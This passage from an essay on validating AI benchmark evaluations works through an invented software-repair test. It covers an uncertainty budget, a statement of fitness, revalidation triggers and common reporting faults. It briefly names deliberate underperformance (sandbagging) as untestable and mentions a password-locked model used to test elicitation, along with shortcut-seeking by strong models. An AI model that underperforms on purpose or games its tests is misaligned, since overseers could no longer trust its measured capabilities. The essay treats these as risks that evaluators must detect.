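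One part of the same draft comes close to requiring validation. Its default profile for datasets has a field for how the provider measured the dataset's quality and suitability, which is mandatory if the dataset has a defined intended use. A benchmark's tasks would count as such a dataset. But the field doesn't cover the harness or the scorer, and a model provider may relax the requirement if it lacks the information or can't reveal it.

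*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and is the most detailed of the three. It covers the number of runs, the uncertainty, the elicitation, and whether the evaluator compared an automatic grader with human graders. McCaslin and colleagues say it addresses the quality of the reporting, not of the test.

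| Laboratory record | NIST AI 300-1, default model profile | STREAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Procedure | Evaluation methodology (recommended) | Items, scoring, model version, elicitation, number of runs |
| Requirements for the method | No field | No criterion |
| Performance characteristics | Robustness and reliability metrics (optional) | Uncertainty, grader checks, results under other test conditions |
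| Results | Metrics and results (recommended) | Performance statistics and a human or other baseline |
| Statement that the method is fit for its use | No field | No criterion |

STREAM does have a criterion for which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, but that is a threshold for the model's score, like the company's 70%. Neither document has a place for a requirement for the method, like the company's ±10 points, which limits how far the score may be from the true value.

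Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. They chose these reports partly because the three were among the most detailed at the time. Overall, 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more of the reports, but the reports did worse on individual tests. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another, and the Gemini report never met more than 5 of 19. None of the three gave an example question, the full elicitation procedure or concrete results that would have overturned its conclusions.

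All three graders helped write STREAM. The companies published their reports before it existed, so the scores don't measure compliance, but they do show what information the reports left out. For example, the o3 report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. When the test's developer later required models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest the easier version may have been saturated. A stated working range would have warned readers that equal scores might not mean equal ability.

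Some evaluators report that a method has failed. In a June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave three very different time horizons and said that none was a robust measurement. This is close to a laboratory's statement of fitness, although METR had no numerical requirement to compare the results with.

### The top of the report

The rest of this section writes up the software-repair test. The figures are invented, and most come from the experiments in earlier sections.

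| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Intended use | To decide whether a model repairs more than 70% of minor faults in the company's projects. Engineers check every repair before release. |
| Measurand | The expected share of successful attempts by a named model version in harness 1.0, over faults that a user reported, a person repaired in under a day and automated tests can check |
| Procedure | Version 1.1: task set 1.1 (100 final tasks), harness 1.0, hidden tests 1.0, up to 20 prompts tried on 296 tuning tasks, 100 steps per attempt, one run a day for five days, the developer's endpoint |
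| Models covered | M1, M2 and M3, from three providers, with at least one above 70% on the tuning tasks and at least one below |
| Requirement | Uncertainty of no more than ±10 points at about 95% confidence, which the company set before the experiments |
| Excluded | Large redesigns, other companies' software, a model's maximum capability, and scores from any other harness |

The report includes the sentence about engineers checking repairs because the 70% figure depends on those checks. The company's engineers calculated it from the cost of checking and discarding bad repairs, so it would no longer apply if the company released repairs unchecked. Princeton's comment points out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for helping a person but inadequate for working alone.

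The last row follows advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science that evaluators should acknowledge what a test leaves out. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar record for verified AI systems that lists excluded uses and any parts the reviewers didn't examine.

The procedure is version 1.1 because the validation led to two changes. The evaluator replaced three tasks that a do-nothing agent could pass, and specified the endpoint after the ruggedness test found that a cloud copy of the model scored 6.5 points lower. The first change came before the other experiments. The second came after the four-evaluator study, so the report has to state that the study's results are for version 1.0.

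### Results for each characteristic

These are the results for M1, the model that scored 62%. The evaluator agreed the limits in the third column with the company before starting.

| Characteristic | Experiment | Limit in the plan | Result | Limit met? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selectivity: weak tests | Run a do-nothing agent and a program that disables the failing check | No passes | No passes on task set 1.1 | Yes |
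| Selectivity: shortcuts | Read one log from each final task | Under 5% of attempts | None in 100 logs, which rules out rates above about 4% | Yes |
| Selectivity: memory | Remove an essential detail from 20 tuning tasks | No passes from memory | Passes from memory on one task | No |
| Bias: scorer | Mark 300 attempts by hand | At most 2 points of added uncertainty | Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.97; adds 1.8 points | Yes |
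| Bias: elicitation | Recover a planted ability from a password-locked model | At least 90% | 95% | Yes |
| Repeatability | Five runs of the final tasks | Standard deviation of at most 4 points | 3.0 points | Yes |
| Intermediate precision | Two runs a day on six days | At most 4 points | 3.2 points | Yes |
| Reproducibility | Four evaluators, five runs each | At most 4 points | 4.5 points (95% interval 3.4 to 14) | No |
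| Robustness | Seven changes in eight runs | No effect above 4 points | Change of provider: −6.5 points | No |
| Working range | Compare precision at different scores | Covers 50% to 90% | 10% to 90% after scorer correction | Yes |

The cloud copy may have caused both the reproducibility and robustness failures. Naming the endpoint should therefore improve reproducibility, but nobody has repeated the study with version 1.1, so the evaluator keeps the larger figure until somebody does.

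The memory failure means the score may be too high for the company's purpose. One task in 20 is 5%, but with so few tasks the true share could be anywhere up to about 25%. The model might also have solved some of the affected tasks without remembering the repair, so the evaluator can't use that share to correct the score.

### The uncertainty budget

An uncertainty budget is a table of everything that could have affected a result, with a standard deviation for each source. Barwick notes that uncertainty is strictly a property of the results, not of the method, so the evaluator works it out for a particular score. Here that score is the average of five runs by one evaluator, 62% before the scorer correction and 67.8% after it.

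The four evaluators' averages had a standard deviation of 3.65 points. This already includes both the differences between evaluators and the run-to-run variation that remains after averaging five runs, so adding repeatability separately would count it twice. The scorer correction divides scores by 0.87, which raises the standard deviation to 4.2 points.

The scorer's error rates are estimated from limited samples. With 200 correct repairs marked by hand, the sensitivity of 0.90 has a standard deviation of 0.021. With 100 broken repairs, the specificity of 0.97 has a standard deviation of 0.017. An error of 0.01 in the sensitivity moves the corrected score by 0.78 points, and the same error in the specificity moves it by 0.37 points.

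| Source | Calculation | Standard deviation (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluator and runs | 3.65 / 0.87 | 4.2 |
| Scorer sensitivity | 2.1 × 0.78 | 1.7 |
| Scorer specificity | 1.7 × 0.37 | 0.6 |
| **Combined, for these 100 tasks** | √(4.2² + 1.7² + 0.6²) | **4.6** |
| Choice of tasks | 3.8 / 0.87 | 4.4 |
| **Combined, for the wider family of faults** | √(4.6² + 4.4²) | **6.3** |

Doubling the first combined figure gives 67.8 ± 9 for these 100 tasks. Doubling the second gives 67.8 ± 12.6 for the wider family. (The evaluator rounds only at the end.)

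The company's measurand covers the wider family, so ±12.6 is the right figure. Eurachem's guide to sampling uncertainty applies the same rule to chemistry. If the customer wants to know about the whole target, not only the portion delivered to the laboratory, sampling is part of the measurement and adds to its uncertainty. For example, a laboratory may measure the lead in one bottle of reservoir water well, but another bottle from the far bank could contain more.

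Evaluator differences and task choice contribute almost equally to the uncertainty, and the scorer contributes much less. Marking another 300 attempts would take about 54 hours and reduce the uncertainty from ±12.6 to about ±12.4, so the money is better spent elsewhere.

Even ±12.6 is slightly too narrow. Multiplying by 2 gives about 95% confidence only when each standard deviation comes from plenty of data, and the largest one for the fixed tasks comes from only four evaluators. The Welch–Satterthwaite formula, a standard adjustment for small samples, replaces the 2 with about 2.7 for the fixed tasks and 2.1 for the wider family, which gives uncertainties of about ±12.5 and ±13.5. The evaluator reports the simpler figures and mentions the adjustment beside them.

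The 3-point allowance for incomplete elicitation stays outside the budget because it applies in one direction only.

### What the validation did not establish

Barwick says the laboratory should weigh the risk that each omission creates. The evaluator does this by asking how each omission could affect the company's decision.

| Not established | Reason | Possible effect on the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
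| How much M1's memory of published repairs raises its score | A comparison with 50 newer faults can detect only a gap of about 16 points | The company adopts a model that does worse on new faults |
| Reproducibility for M2 and M3 | Testing all three models would have tripled the cost of the study | The ±12.6 could be too small for these models |
| How much ability the procedure misses in M1 itself | The password-locked model is a different model with a different obstacle | The company rejects a model that a better prompt would have helped |
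| Effects of two settings changing together | The eight-run design can't separate them | Another evaluator's score shifts for no visible reason |
| Deliberate underperformance | No known experiment can rule it out | The company rejects a capable model |

The first gap could do the most damage because the test's error would favor a purchase. Detecting a difference of about 7 points would take about 400 old and 400 new faults, and the company doesn't have that many new ones. The evaluator can repeat the comparison each year as more faults arrive.

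### The statement of fitness

The evaluator now compares the uncertainty with the requirement. The company accepts ±10 points, and the method delivers ±12.6, so it fails. NIBSC's question about the effect of a failed criterion leads to a narrower use that the evidence does support:

> Procedure 1.1 does not meet the requirement of ±10 points, so it is not fit for deciding whether every model is above or below 70%. It is fit for identifying models whose success rate is far from 70%. A corrected score above about 83% shows that a model is above 70%, and one below about 57% shows that it is below. M1 scored 67.8 ± 12.6, so this test cannot place it above or below 70%. The statement assumes that the differences between evaluators measured on M1 also apply to M2 and M3, which nobody has tested.

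Before the scorer correction, the two limits are raw scores of about 75% and 53%. They come from adding and subtracting the uncertainty at M1's score. That uncertainty changes somewhat with the score, so a model close to either limit needs its own uncertainty budget.

The interval for M1 runs from 55% to 80%. For the fixed 100 tasks alone, it would run from about 59% to 77%. Both intervals include 70%, so changing the measurand wouldn't be enough to support the decision.

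The company has three ways to get a clearer answer. It could pay for about 320 final tasks instead of 100, which would reduce one evaluator's uncertainty to ±10. It could average the scores of four evaluators, which would give an uncertainty of about ±10.4. Or it could pay the evaluators to repeat their study with the endpoint named. If the differences between evaluators almost vanished, the uncertainty would be about ±10 with the existing tasks.

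But none of these would show whether M1 is above or below 70% unless its score also changed, because 67.8 is too close to 70 to tell even with an uncertainty of ±10. A model this close to 70% will probably cost about as much as it saves, so the company loses little by choosing on price or by trying the model on real faults for a month.

Under lessons learned, the evaluator writes that it should have drawn up the budget before the collaborative study. By the end of the repeatability and scorer experiments, the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, run-to-run chance and scorer errors already came to ±9.9. That left almost no allowance for differences between evaluators, and any realistic figure for those differences would have broken the requirement. The evaluator could have told the company this before the four evaluators made 25,600 attempts.

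### Changes that call for revalidation

Barwick's template lists changes to the method and a period of non-use as reasons to validate again. Kalkar and colleagues want assessors to review a finding whenever the company deploys an updated model or makes a transformative change to the technology around it, because risk and performance can change with the configuration.

The evaluator lists the likely changes in advance, along with the experiments each would require. Without this list, people tend to decide that a change is minor because a full validation takes a lot of work.

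| Change | What the evaluator repeats |
| --- | --- |
| A new model, or a new version of M1, M2 or M3 | The entry check, the scorer's error rates, the log reading, the memory check and the repeatability runs |
| A correction to the hidden tests | Both controls; the marking of saved repairs and both error rates |
| A change to the harness | Runs of all three models in the old and new harness on tuning tasks; the ruggedness test if tools or limits changed |
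| New or replaced tasks | Both controls and the working range; a new version number for the task set |
| The control model crosses an action line | Every commercial test since the last good control run, after the evaluator has found the cause |
| A model passes more than 40 of the 50 range-check tasks | The working range, with harder tasks |
| Six months without use | A run of the control model and one full test of M1, if its provider still offers it |
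| The company stops checking repairs by hand | Everything from the requirement down |

The first row will apply most often, because providers release models every few months. The evaluator has to repeat about half of the validation for each new model.

Kalkar and colleagues also want verification to continue after deployment, because the results of one-off checks become outdated. The company can easily do this by tracking how many repairs its engineers accept. Suppose it adopts a model that scored 86%, but in the first three months its engineers accept only 240 of 400 repairs, or 60%. The gap is far outside the uncertainty, so the evaluator should look for a cause, such as memorised repairs or a change in the faults that users report.

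### Error bars from task sampling alone

Some validation reports look complete and are still wrong. The most common fault is an interval that covers only the choice of tasks.

For benchmarks that use an LLM judge, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) notes that existing statistical advice covers only chance in the choice of items and in the model's answers. The paper identifies the missing term as the judge's bias towards particular systems, which adding judges reduces but adding test items doesn't. Published claims often rest on small gaps, such as 7.4 against 7.2 on MT-Bench.

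The software-repair test is scored by test code instead of a judge, but differences between evaluators affect its results in the same way. If the evaluator counted only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and run-to-run chance, it would report ±9.3 and meet the company's requirement of ±10, but the true figure, which includes differences between evaluators, is ±12.6.

A larger test makes the fault worse. With 1,000 tasks, the task-only interval would shrink to ±2.9, while the full uncertainty would still be about ±9. A model scoring 74% would seem clearly above the line, and the company would buy it without enough evidence.

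A reviewer can catch this by looking at the formula. If the uncertainty is only the standard deviation across tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks, it leaves out variation from evaluators, prompts and the scorer.

### Validation on weaker models only

Older and smaller models are cheap to run, so an evaluator may validate a method on them and then apply it to a new leading model.

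Reusing one model's error rates for another causes a larger scoring error when the second model is strong, so a scorer fault that barely affects weak models can decide the result for a strong one. Suppose the test code passes 90% of the validation models' correct repairs but only 80% of the new model's. If the new model repairs 85% of the faults, its corrected score will be 75%, which is 10 points too low. With the same pass rates, a model that repairs 30% of the faults would score 27%, only 3 points too low.

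Selectivity has the same problem, because stronger models may find shortcuts that weaker ones miss, as in CAISI's Cybench logs.

A reviewer should compare the highest corrected score among the validation models with the score that the report supports. Barwick's advice to cover a representative range of sample types and levels applies here, but it is harder to follow at the frontier, where no stronger model exists to validate on. The evaluator then has to measure the scorer's error rates on the new model itself and read that model's logs, as the revalidation table requires.

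### Limits set after the results

The company asked for ±10 points and got ±12.6. An evaluator that wanted to please its customer could list the requirement as ±13 points in the final report and mark it as met, and nothing in the results table would look wrong.

The same thing can happen with less intent to mislead. Suppose a model has a corrected score of 81%. With the usual factor of 2, a score must be above about 83% to show that the model is over the line, so the result is inconclusive. But the company mainly fears buying a bad model, so the evaluator could use a one-sided test at 95% confidence, which has a factor of 1.64. The limit then falls to about 80.4%, and the model passes. Either factor is defensible if the evaluator chooses it before the test, but not after seeing the 81%, because the choice would then depend on the score.

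Barwick's two signatures exist for this reason. A reviewer should check that the approved plan predates the first result, that the limits in the two documents match, and that the report explains where each limit came from. Barwick accepts the current state of the art as a source for a target, so a limit close to the result isn't proof of misconduct. But if the limit is ±13, the result is ±12.6 and there is no dated plan, the reader can't tell whether the limit was set before the result was known.

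AI reports rarely allow this check. One STREAM criterion is whether the developer registered in advance the results that would overturn its conclusions, but none of the three reports that Reed and colleagues graded gave any concrete ones. A registered limit can still be a bad one, as Zhu and Zhang's unattainable requirement for matching rankings showed. But because they had registered it, they had to report the failure and work out why.
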